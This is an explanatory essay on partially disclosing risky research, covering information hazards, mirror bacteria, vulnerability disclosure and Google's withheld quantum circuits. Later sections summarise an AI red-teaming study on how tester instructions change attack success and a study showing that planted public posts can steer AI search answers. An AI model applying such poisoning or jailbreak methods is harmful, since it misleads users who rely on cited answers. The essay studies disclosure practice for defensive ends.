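# Partial disclosure of risky research: publishing what supports a recommendation while withholding what would help misuse

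## What partial disclosure is and why researchers use it

Partial disclosure means publishing part of a research finding and withholding the rest because it could help someone do harm. Researchers in biology, computer security, cryptography and artificial intelligence do this. Usually they have found a danger that other people ought to act on, and they cannot describe it fully without also explaining how to cause it.

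In a typical case from 2013, researchers at California's health department announced a new strain of the bacterium that makes botulinum toxin, one of the most dangerous toxins to humans. They withheld genetic information about the strain because nobody knew of an antidote at the time, according to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017). Doctors and health officials learned that the toxin existed, but its sequence stayed out of public databases.

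The Californian group had two simpler options, publishing everything or publishing nothing. Full publication would have let any laboratory check the claim and start on a treatment, but it would also have given the same material to anyone who wanted the toxin. Publishing nothing would have kept the material from all of them, but nobody would have prepared for the toxin. In the early 2000s, the editors of major life sciences journals issued a joint statement that allowed for full, partial or no publication. They promised to publish enough detail for others to repeat an experiment, and they accepted that an editor might sometimes have to ask for changes to a paper or reject it. More than a decade later, the National Academies found that no agreed guidelines told editors when to do either.

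### Information hazards

The underlying danger is usually called an information hazard, a term from the philosopher Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011). It is a risk that arises because true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. Bostrom catalogues these harms without weighing them against the benefits of knowledge, so calling something an information hazard does not establish that anyone should withhold it.

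A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard needs no such detail. The idea of a nuclear fission bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, and once someone demonstrates that the bomb works, others know that the effort will be worthwhile.

An attention hazard can exist even when every fact is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has a vast number of possible methods to choose from and does not know which are worth the effort, and a prominent warning shortens the search. Clumsy secrecy can also draw attention. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

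A signalling hazard comes from what communicating reveals about the sender. Bostrom gives the example of serious academics who avoid a subject because it attracts cranks, leaving an important danger unstudied. Partial disclosure also sends a signal, because a laboratory that announces it is withholding a method tells its rivals and adversaries that it has one.

Withholding works much better against some of these hazards than against others. Cutting a sequence from a paper removes the data, but readers can still get the idea from the abstract, and a visible gap may draw more attention than the full text would have. An author who publishes in part is therefore betting that the withheld detail is what a malicious reader lacks.

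Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, describes a case in which that bet would have been a poor one. A team had reported making a pox virus in the laboratory. Specialists in synthetic biology already knew this was feasible, and the new exposure came from news articles that explained the implications to everyone else. Esvelt also claims that worse material is freely available online, and says he deliberately left out the citations. This is a small example of partial disclosure, and it has the usual drawback that readers must either trust the claim or search for the evidence themselves.

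### Accident risk and misuse

Accident risk is harm that could follow from well-intentioned work. Misuse is deliberate, and a misuse pathway is the set of steps by which someone could use a finding to cause harm. According to *Biosecurity in an age of open science*, the United States realised in 2015 that it had accidentally sent out live anthrax instead of the inactivated kind, in 575 shipments to eight countries over a decade. In October 2001, somebody misused anthrax by mailing it to members of Congress and the media.

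A warning about an accident risk needs to reach anyone who might do the dangerous work in good faith, with enough detail for them to recognise the work. Publicising a misuse pathway mostly helps people who would misuse it, unless someone can use the information to build a defence. When the warning can be separated from the pathway, an author can publish the warning and withhold the pathway.

Information that supports a recommendation cannot always be separated from information that would help misuse. In 2001 Australian researchers published a study in which an altered mouse virus killed even vaccinated mice. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2019), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, report that the Australian government thought it safer to publish, largely because another group might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without realizing what could follow. Critics replied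 that the study showed how someone might make smallpox worse. The same few facts that a careful laboratory needed in order to avoid such work would also be useful to a malicious one.

Some harms come from neither misuse nor accidents. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) describe how competitive pressure can cause damage even when nobody intends harm and every system works as designed. News that a result is possible could start a race that causes such damage, whatever details researchers withhold.

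### Delay, staged release and classification

People often confuse partial disclosure, which may withhold some details permanently, with delayed publication, which eventually releases everything. The standard form of delay in computer security is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which means telling those who can fix a flaw first and publishing the details after a fix or a deadline. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives the maker 90 days. If a fix reaches users in that time, the team publishes its technical report 30 days later. Otherwise, it normally publishes at the deadline.

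The two can overlap. Since July 2025, Project Zero has also announced a flaw's existence within about a week of reporting it. Willis (2025), who introduced the policy for the team, called it "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". One entry on Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page lists Apple, a product called Image Frameworks, a report date of 30 October 2026 and a deadline of 28 January 2027. The flaw is partially disclosed for those three months, and the end date is public.

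*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes staged release, in which a developer releases an AI model in steps over a set period and uses the intervals to watch for malicious use and study possible harms. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, a text-generating model. It published the smallest of four versions in February and held back the larger ones for fear of fake news, impersonation and automated abuse, then released them one at a time over nine months. By the time OpenAI released the full version, students at Brown University had published a similar model, and Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) had found minimal evidence of misuse, which they reported in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*.

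In a staged release, a developer withholds a working tool that it normally intends to release later. The tool can leak before then. In 2022, Stability AI at first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service, but the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, leaked 12 days later. Developers still use staged release. In 2026, Anthropic kept its model Claude Mythos Preview out of general release while selected organisations used it to find and repair software flaws. *The time window before biological AI spreads* (Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings, 2026) presents this case as an example for biology to follow.

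Classification is a legal power of the state. Under the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), only designated officials may make the initial decision to classify information, and only if the US government owns it, controls it or had it produced. The order forbids classifying basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security. An older presidential directive, the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), asked that federally funded fundamental research stay unrestricted as far as possible, and made classification the way to control it when national security required that. A university biologist or an independent security researcher has no power to classify, so any withholding they do is voluntary and does not bind another laboratory that finds the same thing.

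One provision of the order does resemble partial disclosure. When only a small part of an otherwise open document is secret, officials must move that part into a classified addendum whenever practicable, so that the rest can circulate. Unlike an author who cuts a paragraph from a manuscript, they must also record who classified the material, why, and what date or event will end the secrecy.

### Why computer security and biology formed different habits

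Computer security leans towards eventually publishing the details of a flaw, mainly because defenders can usually act on them. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) explain in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that programmers can often write a patch within weeks, that the patch removes the flaw completely, and that automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw on their own, so withholding the details protects users less than it seems to.

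Project Zero's record supports this. Under its deadline, software makers had fixed 95.5 per cent of the 2,131 flaws it had counted by July 2025. Before that, the team's members had let them choose the publication date for over a decade, and many fixes took more than six months while some never came. The team adds that attackers study security patches and quickly work out the details of a flaw, even when the maker and the researcher try to hide them.

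Biological vulnerabilities often can't be patched the way software can. Some viruses, such as HIV, are very hard to vaccinate against, and publication loses much of its protective value when no defence is in prospect. The value of publishing depends more on how hard a weakness is to fix than on the field. Shevlane and Dafoe cite a 2003 paper on a weakness in master-key systems for buildings, whose author saw no simple and fully effective remedy short of replacing the systems. They suspect that openness also has weaker security benefits in AI research than in computer security, and they warn AI researchers against adopting computer security's disclosure practices wholesale.

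Shevlane and Dafoe place biosecurity among the more secretive fields, but Esvelt thinks that science at present plainly errs on the side of spreading everything. The available figures don't settle how much biologists withhold. The US government's biosecurity advisory board reviewed only six manuscripts between 2005 and 2012, including the bird flu papers that it at first advised against publishing, but nobody collects figures on how many papers journals alter or reject for security reasons. Biologists have argued about withholding for two decades without developing much of a routine for it. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* (Millett, 2024) lists worrying ways to handle a flaw in the tools that screen orders for synthetic DNA, such as publishing it without a fix or setting an impossible deadline, but Millett thought it much harder to say what good conduct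 would be.

The assumption that software can be repaired quickly is becoming harder to defend. Willis's reason for the early alerts was that, once a component's maker has a fix, the companies that build on the component often take time to pass it to users. Anthropic stated that the roughly 50 partners who first used Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Trump and colleagues argue that at that scale, flaws can be found faster than institutions can check and repair them. They still expect biology to be slower, since assessing a worrying model there may take weeks or months. They consider the 30 days of early government access in a June 2026 White House order on cybersecurity a poor guide to biological readiness.

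### The case against a single scale

Lewis and colleagues argue that, at least in biology, it is misleading to picture openness and secrecy as two ends of a line on which each field or author picks a point. Their first reason is that information does not divide neatly into safe and dangerous. An account of how a common medicine works could help someone defeat it, while an alarming result may prompt work on a defence.

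Researchers next consider who might use the information. If the likely adversaries are few and sophisticated, they probably already know any fact that is easy to discover, so sharing it mostly helps defenders. But when there are many unskilled adversaries, the same fact may be one that most of them would never work out alone. The right amount of openness therefore depends on the audience as well as the content.

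Both openness and secrecy can backfire. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons, Japan took this as a sign that such weapons were worth having. In the botulinum case, the problem was secrecy. Few groups could work on a countermeasure without the sequence, and when other laboratories did obtain the strain, their tests contradicted the original findings by showing that existing antitoxins worked. Withholding the sequence had probably delayed the correction of that mistake.

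Lewis and colleagues ask which form of disclosure gives well-meaning users the greatest advantage over malicious ones, rather than how open researchers should be. Their question brings in options that a single scale from closed to open leaves out, such as checking who receives the details or publishing a result without pointing out how someone could abuse it. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly separate what a researcher shares, with whom, and when.

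The argument is convincing as a criticism of the scale but weaker as a guide to action. It rests on three case studies, and to apply it, authors would have to predict who their adversaries will be and what those people already know, which authors are poorly placed to judge. Lewis and colleagues also concede that obscurity may offer less protection as the scientific literature becomes easier to read.

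### What a partial release has to answer

The botulinum case shows the decisions that partial publication requires. The Californian researchers had to decide what to withhold, and chose the sequence. They had to consider whether a capable reader could work it out from the papers and other public material. Readers needed some reason to believe a claim they could not check, and this was the weakest part of the release, since the claim turned out to be wrong. Laboratories that develop antitoxins had a good reason to see the sequence, so someone had to decide who would get it and on what terms. The protection also had to be worth the delay to a treatment. In 2013 the researchers proposed the omission and the journal agreed to it.

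## Dividing a finding: which parts the recommendation needs

A researcher who plans to publish only part of a finding has to know which parts the recommendation depends on. One way to find out is to write the argument as premises and a conclusion, then remove each premise in turn and check whether the conclusion still follows. The published part has to include the premises the conclusion needs, with enough evidence for readers to accept them. The researcher can consider withholding the rest.

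The warning about mirror bacteria that 38 scientists published in December 2024 shows how this works. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from one form and its proteins from one form. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would use the opposite forms throughout. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) argued that immune systems and natural predators might largely fail to recognise such an organism, and that nobody should create it.

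### The argument as premises and a conclusion

The core of their argument has four premises:

1. Unless someone raises concerns, well-intentioned scientists will probably create mirror bacteria eventually.
2. Mirror bacteria that escaped from a laboratory could do severe and irreversible harm to people, animals and plants.
3. Containment can fail, and no countermeasure is likely to stop the spread worldwide.
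4. The benefits are limited, and scientists could obtain most of them in other ways.

The conclusion that nobody should create mirror bacteria follows from the risk of an accident alone. None of the four premises involves a person who wants to cause harm. An author could add a fifth, that a state or terrorist group might build the organism deliberately, as one more reason to accept the conclusion.

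A rough calculation shows when an author can leave misuse out of the argument. Let A and M be the expected harm from accidents and from misuse that a measure would prevent, and let C be its cost, including any research lost. The measure is worthwhile if A + M is greater than C. If A alone is greater than C, misuse only strengthens a case that already holds. If A is smaller than C but A + M is larger, the recommendation depends on misuse, and a reader who sees only the accident argument ought to reject it. For example, if C is 10, the author can omit misuse when A is 15 and M is 5, but not when A is 6 and M is 8.

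Few authors could estimate these numbers, and readers will disagree about them. Someone who trusts laboratory containment will put A close to zero, and will then find an argument that omits misuse very weak. So an author who drops the misuse premise should be confident that the accident premises will persuade the people who have to act.

A single report can also make several recommendations that rest on different premises. Adamala and colleagues wanted funders to refuse work aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and accident risk is enough to support that. They extended the recommendation to bacteria with built-in containment. Accident risk partly supports this extension, because evolution or human error could defeat the safeguards. A reader who was confident in the safeguards would also need their further argument that someone could remove them fairly easily once a contained strain existed.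 Adamala and colleagues also proposed considering systems to monitor purchases of certain mirror-image ingredients. Scientists who have accepted the warning will not buy these ingredients to make mirror bacteria, so monitoring is mostly useful against people who have ignored it.

Almost the only reason to screen DNA orders is to prevent misuse. Companies that make synthetic DNA compare orders with known dangerous sequences and check who is buying. Screening might occasionally catch an honest laboratory that had not realised what it was ordering, but that would hardly justify checking every customer's identity. Anyone who recommends screening therefore has to state that somebody might order DNA to build a harmful agent.

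The author can state that premise in one sentence and still withhold which agents are most worrying, which sequences the screening software misses, and how a customer might disguise an order. A recommendation to repair the software also needs the premise that it currently misses some sequences. Microsoft researchers made that public in 2025 while restricting access to the details.

### Four levels of detail

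Once an author knows which premises to keep, they still have to decide how much detail each one needs. The table lists four levels of detail. In it, a "reviewer" is anyone who has to check the claim, such as a journal's referee, and a "defender" is anyone who could build protection against the danger.

| Level of detail | Policymaker | Defender | Reviewer | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A danger exists | Needs it to take up the subject | Needs it to start work | Cannot check anything with this alone | Learns where to look, if the subject was obscure |
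| How large it is | Needs it to justify the cost of a rule | Needs it to set priorities | Needs the estimate and its basis | Learns whether the effort is worthwhile |
| What kind of mechanism | Needs enough to define what a rule covers | Usually needs it to design detection or treatment | Needs it to judge whether the claim is plausible | Can search much less |
| A working method | Rarely needs it | Sometimes needs it, for example to test a repair | Needs it to repeat the result, unless there is other proof | Gains the most |

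Policymakers usually need only the first two levels and an outline of the third. The hardest conflict is in the bottom row, where the reviewer and the attacker want the same information for opposite reasons. The top row also carries some risk, since even a bare warning can be an attention hazard.

*Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) advises governments to tailor what they tell the public, researchers, businesses and agencies about mirror life, and also to be transparent. These two principles conflict slightly. Anyone can read a public message, even one meant for someone else, so an attacker learns whatever is in the most detailed version, and a policymaker who finds a more alarming version elsewhere may wonder why the official one was milder. An author who tailors messages should vary the amount of detail but keep the claims the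 same.

### The mirror bacteria report

In the mirror bacteria case, the first level had been public for decades. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) traces the earliest warning to Purdue University chemists, in a brief response to another team's 1992 report of the first mirror-image protein. Synthetic biologists didn't take the threat seriously because the technology seemed too remote. In 2019 some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists, with no specialists in immunology or infectious disease among them, met to suggest ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were among their favourites.

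Scientists changed their minds about mirror bacteria when they looked at the mechanism. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was unconcerned at first because the mammalian immune system can make antibodies against almost any shape, but he became worried after considering the earlier steps by which a body detects an invader. John Glass, a synthetic biologist at the J. Craig Venter Institute, did not believe the danger could be real until two visitors went through the arguments and counterarguments with him. Most of the 38 scientists started out sceptical, and a statement that mirror bacteria might be very dangerous would probably not have persuaded them. They were also about to ask their colleagues to give up a project that some of them had wanted to pursue for years, so their recommendation needed the third level.

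The group did much of this work in private. Esvelt, who leads a research group at the MIT Media Lab, took his concern to the Stanford microbiologist David Relman in February 2022. Relman asked leading ecologists, microbiologists and immunologists to look for flaws in it, and they found none. Through late 2023 and early 2024, a larger group tried to disprove the hypothesis that mirror cells would be an existential threat. Later in 2024, before the public could read the argument, its members briefed the White House, the United Nations, and the British and Singaporean governments, among others.

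The 299-page *Technical Report on Mirror Bacteria* (2024), which accompanied the article, includes a rationale for public release. The group accepted that the report would draw attention to something potentially destructive. It did not think publicity was always the best response to a threat, but it gave two reasons for choosing it this time.

One aim of the warning about mirror life was to prevent accidents and well-intentioned development. Many scientists had a long-term ambition to create mirror life, and several funders had supported it. Unless somebody raised serious concerns, that work would probably have continued until it succeeded. Scientists who were unaware of the danger might also have made some of the riskiest modifications for innocent reasons. Only wide awareness could prevent this, because the people who needed the warning were scattered across several fields and did not know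 they needed it.

The other reason was to prevent misuse. The group estimated that creating mirror bacteria within a decade would take an effort on the scale of the Human Genome Project, with many skilled scientists, a large budget and unrestricted access to specialised supplies. Malicious actors would struggle to do this alone, but would find it easier if honest scientists had already developed the difficult components. The group wanted the discussion to begin while mirror bacteria were still very hard to make, because warning those scientists would help to keep them that way.

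The group concluded that disclosure gave would-be attackers "very little actionable information" in the near term. That seems reasonable for 2024, mainly because the task was so difficult that nobody had a working method, which left nothing at the fourth level to withhold. The limit to the near term matters because the group expected technical progress to lower the barriers. The 299-page report will remain public as that happens, so an attacker in 2040 could read it with much better tools. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board noted that recent progress on mirror molecules could already make a mirror microbe cheaper to create.

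The public material is also more specific than a bare warning. The article outlines, in general terms, more than one route to a mirror bacterium and identifies components that governments might control. The rationale gives an example of a dangerous modification that a well-meaning scientist might make for convenience. Both details support the recommendations, because regulators and laboratories need to know which components to control and which modifications to avoid. A malicious reader can also learn something from them about which parts are difficult. Neither the article nor the rationale lists anything that the group removed, so an outsider cannot tell whether it withheld any details, and the report may be closer to full publication than to partial disclosure.

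The group discussed misuse openly. Half of its rationale is about preventing misuse, and the article mentions intentional misuse when it explains why contained strains would not be secure. Think Global Health's *Mirror Life* discusses it more directly, and raises the possibility that an extremist group could pursue mirror bacteria to cause as much harm as possible. This is still only the first level of detail about misuse, with a little of the second, and the recommendations did not need more.

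The case was weakest on the size of the danger. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out the worst outcome they described, but they gave no probability for it. According to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, "may" and "possible" appear hundreds of times in the technical report. Some scientists thought the danger was inflated. Others pointed out that certain sugars already exist in both left- and right-handed forms, including in pathogens, and that the immune system can recognise both. This doubt comes from missing evidence, so full disclosure would not have removed it.

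Publication also had effects that the rationale does not cover. In Stanford University's *Potential risks of mirror life* (2024), one of the report's authors worried that publication would add to public fear of biotechnology, but preferred to have that fear in the open, where scientists could respond to it. On an online forum, one reader of the *Technical Report on Mirror Bacteria* welcomed having at least one worst-case biological risk that people could discuss in reasonable detail. Secrecy had made it hard for outsiders to judge how serious such risks were. Another reader replied that the public debate over making viruses more dangerous had already supplied some examples.

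### How AI researchers divide their findings

AI laboratories divide findings in a similar way when they release a model. They usually publish a system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards. A card may state whether the model has reached a threshold for helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, often with some scores, but it generally omits the test questions and the model's most dangerous answers. Publishing the questions could also spoil the test, because later models might learn them in training. The card gives policymakers the first two levels of detail, but reviewers cannot recompute the scores.

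That score may be hard to interpret, as Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system produce harmful output. They studied how far the result depends on the instructions given to the testers. They rewrote five real sets of instructions for three kinds of harm, at three levels of specificity. An AI model followed the resulting 45 versions to generate 22,500 attacks on five models, including a copy of itself. Some of the responses were unusable.

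Attacks succeeded 21.7 per cent of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4 per cent when they did not. Changing the kind of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as changing the model under attack, at 1.31. The evidence about examples is weaker than the evidence about kinds of harm, because the original sets of instructions with examples also differed in other ways from those without. Another limitation is that a single AI model judged nearly 21,000 responses. Even so, if a laboratory reports a low score without describing its instructions, readers cannot tell whether the model is safe or the test was poorly directed.

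Feffer and colleagues propose that when red-teaming instructions are too risky to print, testers describe them along thirteen dimensions, including length, how narrowly they define the risk and what expertise the testers had. This applies the third level of detail to a test, and it would let a reviewer compare two exercises without seeing either set of instructions. In the 228 exercises and methods they reviewed, some researchers printed full instructions, some withheld them to prevent misuse, and others mentioned red-teaming without describing the instructions.

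Feffer and colleagues' own ethics statement is a clear example of a divided finding. The experiments produced some dangerous text, and the paper reproduces only enough of it to show that it contained technical detail, stopping before the operative steps. They will give the full collection of attacks and responses to researchers and affected developers who request it. But the reproducibility statement lists the same attacks and responses among the supplementary material, then refers readers to the ethics statement for the conditions of release. The two statements are compatible only if circulation of the supplementary files is restricted, which Feffer and colleagues do not state explicitly. An author who divides a finding needs to apply the division to the appendices and data files as well as the main text.

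They also withhold the identity of one commercial model until their paper is formally published, but they do this for peer review, so it isn't partial disclosure. Papers leave things out for many ordinary reasons, and readers can tell that something was left out for security only if the author says so.

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, were more explicit about what they published and what they withheld. They tested whether ordinary posts on public websites could influence the answers of AI services that search the web and cite sources. Within seven days of publication, eight of the ten services cited a concept the researchers had invented. The researchers also paid a marketing company 14 dollars to promote another invented topic. The company published 13 posts, and one service cited one of them within an hour.

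They published these measurements and withheld their templates for generating posts, along with other tools that would make manipulation easier. They may release summary data after a review. All ten services received a report of the findings, and six acknowledged it.

Liu and colleagues gave three reasons for publishing: companies already sell this kind of manipulation; the measurements are likely to help defenders more than manipulators, who can buy the practical knowledge; and without the measurements, nobody could assess how serious the problem is. The third reason follows directly from the recommendation's premises, because a recommendation to change how these services choose their sources needs evidence that the way they choose now can be exploited.

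If anyone can buy the whole service for 14 dollars, withholding the templates cannot prevent much manipulation, though they do not discuss this consequence of their first reason. Withholding the templates was still sensible, because no recommendation in the paper depended on them and readers lost little. They did publish more sensitive material, their measurements of which websites and how many posts work best, and they acknowledge that someone could repurpose it. But those measurements were the finding, and without them the paper could not have shown how large the problem was.

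### Findings that resist division

Some findings have no safe part that can support the recommendation on its own. This usually happens when the recommendation is to use the thing that might cause harm.

AI safety research offers many possible examples of work that can also advance capabilities. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the developer uses their preferences to adjust the model. This can train a model to refuse harmful requests, and it can also train a model to follow instructions better, which makes the product more capable and easier to sell. In a forum discussion, *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, one commenter argued that much of the safety work at AI companies had in practice helped them ship products and advance capabilities. That is one person's judgement and does not establish how large the effect was. Others make the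 same point about scalable oversight, methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check.

Suppose a laboratory finds a training method that makes models both more honest and more capable. It could announce that the method exists and report how much honesty improved. But if it recommends that other laboratories adopt the method, they need the method itself, and so does anyone who only wants a more capable model. Removing the section on capability would not hide that improvement, because readers would discover it when they ran the method.

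The laboratory would also have a commercial reason to keep the method secret, so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it was withholding the method for safety or to stay ahead of competitors. One suggestion is that a trusted intermediary judge which details can safely pass between laboratories, but this would not separate two effects that come from the same procedure. The main worry here may also be competition rather than misuse.

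Policymakers want better evidence before they regulate mirror life research, and critics of the warning about its dangers have asked for experiments on how the immune system responds to mirror molecules. Fady, Winthrope and colleagues (2026) warn in *Gap consolidation of the mirror life evidence base* that many apparent gaps in knowledge are also technical barriers to creating mirror life. Filling them indiscriminately would help policymakers estimate the danger, but it would also make mirror life easier to create and could produce false reassurance.

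They propose dividing the research before anyone does it, by identifying questions that would improve preparedness without lowering the barriers. Adamala and colleagues had similarly proposed studies of mirror molecules and the immune system that would not require making a mirror bacterium or its key precursors. This is probably the best available approach when a finding is hard to divide, because a laboratory that never produces the dangerous part doesn't have to withhold it.

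Scientists still disagree about where that boundary lies. Adamala would stop before mirror ribosomes, the structures that would let a cell make mirror proteins. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, thinks they are worth developing because they might produce useful medicines more efficiently. He thinks a mirror ribosome is still far from a living mirror organism, while Adamala thinks the remaining steps would be fairly straightforward. They disagree about which work forms part of a dangerous method, and an author would have to decide that before choosing what to withhold.

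### Would an accident-only argument miss misuse?

An author who warns only about accidents may get measures that work only against accidents. A committee that has heard nothing about misuse will tend to ask for better containment, staff training and promises from funders, which honest scientists will follow but an attacker will ignore. In the case of mirror bacteria, regulators who have heard only about accidents might compromise by permitting strains with built-in safeguards, and an attacker could later use one of those strains as a starting point.

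In the mirror bacteria case, a partial reply is that an attacker would depend on the work of well-meaning scientists. UNESCO has recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation has said it will not fund research leading to a mirror microorganism. These measures mainly constrain people who mean no harm, but they should still make misuse harder if the technical report is right that a malicious group could not easily develop the components by itself.

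The reply is much weaker when an attacker can work alone or buy whatever they lack. Persuading honest customers to order DNA carefully would not stop a dishonest one, and the services that Liu and colleagues studied cannot protect themselves by asking marketing companies to act responsibly. In such cases the objection is correct, and an argument based only on accidents supports the wrong measures.

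Authors can check whether they have removed a premise about misuse that their argument needs by asking who would disobey each recommendation. If a measure has to work against malicious people, they should restore the premise in the most general form that still explains the measure. For example, a proposal to monitor purchases needs a sentence about people who would ignore a ban, but not an account of what they would do with the materials.

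### Is it misleading to publish only some of the reasons?

The other objection is about honesty. Suppose a biologist becomes worried about terrorism and then publishes a paper that discusses only laboratory accidents. Every statement in it may be true, and the argument may be sound, but readers will have the wrong idea of why the biologist wrote it.

A defender of the paper could reply that readers can judge the accident argument without knowing why its author made it. Scientists rarely list all their motives, and having a further reason to propose stopping dangerous work doesn't make the proposal worse. This is a good reply if all that matters is whether the argument is sound.

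Policymakers also need to know what would change the biologist's mind. If a new form of containment made accidents very unlikely, policymakers would expect the biologist to support relaxing the rule. The biologist would refuse and then have to reveal the original concern or invent a new argument. Either would look like bad faith, and people might trust the next warning less. Policymakers might also have designed a different rule if they had known about the original concern.

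The biologist can avoid most of this by briefly stating that deliberate misuse also influenced the recommendation and that the paper omits the details for security reasons. US officials must keep a record when they classify something, and an author who withholds details voluntarily can at least say that something is missing. The statement does signal that misuse is possible, but most readers of a paper on a dangerous organism will already have guessed that.

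Dividing the finding is harder when the possibility of misuse is itself the surprising part, because even a vague sentence might prompt a reader to look for it. The biologist may then have to omit that reason and explain it privately to someone independent. Omitting it leaves readers underinformed, but the published paper should not deceive them by claiming that accidents are the only or main concern.

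The mirror bacteria group largely avoided this problem. According to Ornes, the concern grew partly out of work at Open Philanthropy, a funder whose biosecurity staff were compiling files on catastrophic biological risks. Esvelt, whose research it funded, considered weaponisation an even worse possibility than an accident. The published rationale puts accidents first and misuse second. That order may not match what motivated each of the 38 authors, but the rationale states both concerns. Open Philanthropy's support was also public, which mattered because the funder follows effective altruism, a philosophy of giving that many people distrust. Critics could dispute the group's estimate of the danger without first having to find out who had raised the concern.

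## How readers work out what was withheld

Withholding part of a finding does little good if readers can reconstruct that part, which means working it out from the released part and other public material. Some readers would have found it without help, so the important measure is reconstruction uplift, which is how much more likely a given person or group is to obtain the withheld part with the released part than without it. Uplift varies between readers, since a specialist can use a hint that would mean nothing to an amateur.

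In the best-documented recent case, a Google team announced in March 2026 a way for quantum computers to break a common form of cryptography using far fewer resources, but withheld the design. About two months later, a researcher in France published a design with similar resource requirements.

### What Google withheld, and why

Elliptic-curve cryptography secures Bitcoin, Ethereum and much web traffic. It gives each user a private key for signing messages and a public key that lets anyone check the signature. An ordinary computer can't work out the private key from the public one in any reasonable time. A large quantum computer could do so with Shor's algorithm, which dates from 1994, but nobody has built one large enough. People who have to replace the cryptography therefore rely on estimates of how large the machine would need to be.

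These estimates mainly use the number of logical qubits, which are error-corrected units of quantum memory, and the number of Toffoli gates, which are resource-intensive basic operations. The first determines the size of the machine, and the second largely determines how long the attack takes. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, estimated that breaking the curve behind Bitcoin and Ethereum would take at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, or 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. The earlier design with the fewest gates needed about 200 million, and roughly twice as many qubits as the new estimates. Another design needed only about 1,100 qubits, but more than 100 billion gates.

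The team published these totals and the overall structure of the attack. It withheld the circuits, which set out the exact sequence of operations, and offered a zero-knowledge proof that it had them. Such a proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The security firm Trail of Bits forged one by exploiting bugs in Google's code, which Google has since fixed (*We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, 2026).

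Babbush and colleagues had published earlier work of this kind in full, including their circuits for attacking RSA, another common form of cryptography. They now thought the risk was growing that hostile groups would use detailed designs. They still wanted to publish the totals, because people who overestimate the computing resources an attack needs may put off replacing their cryptography. They also wanted to support the totals with evidence, since an unfounded warning can damage confidence in a currency. They compared their decision to coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which researchers often withhold details for longer when a flaw is hard to fix. Babbush and Neven (2026) reported in Google's public announcement, *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, that the company had consulted the US government, and they urged other research teams to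 do the same.

Gidney (2026), who designed the circuits, writes in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* that he found the improvement about a year earlier and meant to publish it, as he had published similar ones, but this time he met objections. He thought it unlikely that anyone would build a code-breaking quantum computer within years, but he put the chance above 10 per cent. If someone did, some companies, especially hardware makers, might not replace their cryptography in time. The zero-knowledge proof was a compromise, and he admits that he was easy to persuade, partly because he had always wanted to publish one.

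This was a sound way to divide the finding. The advice to replace the cryptography depends on the resources an attack would need, and almost nobody who follows the advice needs the circuits. But the circuits would have had to stay secret for a long time. Google's own deadline for moving to new cryptography is 2029, and Babbush and colleagues expected the change to be especially difficult for some blockchains because so many people have to agree to it.

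### The circuits two months later

Schrottenloher (2026), who works at the French research institute Inria, published a full design and its code in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*. On 1 June, Gidney congratulated him on being the first to match Google's circuits.

Both designs improve point addition, the step that combines two points on the elliptic curve. The attack performs this step 28 times. Each time, it also looks up stored values, which takes about 197,000 more Toffoli gates, and the attack needs 16 more qubits than a single addition. The table uses these figures, which both papers use, to convert the gate and qubit counts for one addition into those for the whole attack.

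| Circuit | One addition: qubits | One addition: Toffoli gates | Whole attack: qubits | Whole attack: Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, saving qubits | 1,175 | 2.70 million | 1,191 | 81 million |
| Schrottenloher, saving qubits | 1,192 | 2.39 million | 1,208 | 72 million |
| Google, saving gates | 1,425 | 2.10 million | 1,441 | 64 million |
| Schrottenloher, saving gates | 1,446 | 1.86 million | 1,462 | 58 million |

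Schrottenloher's circuits need about 1.5 per cent more qubits than Google's and roughly a tenth fewer gates. In his abstract, he gives the saving as 6.5 to 10 per cent. Google's figures are upper limits, so its actual circuits may need slightly fewer qubits or gates than the table shows.

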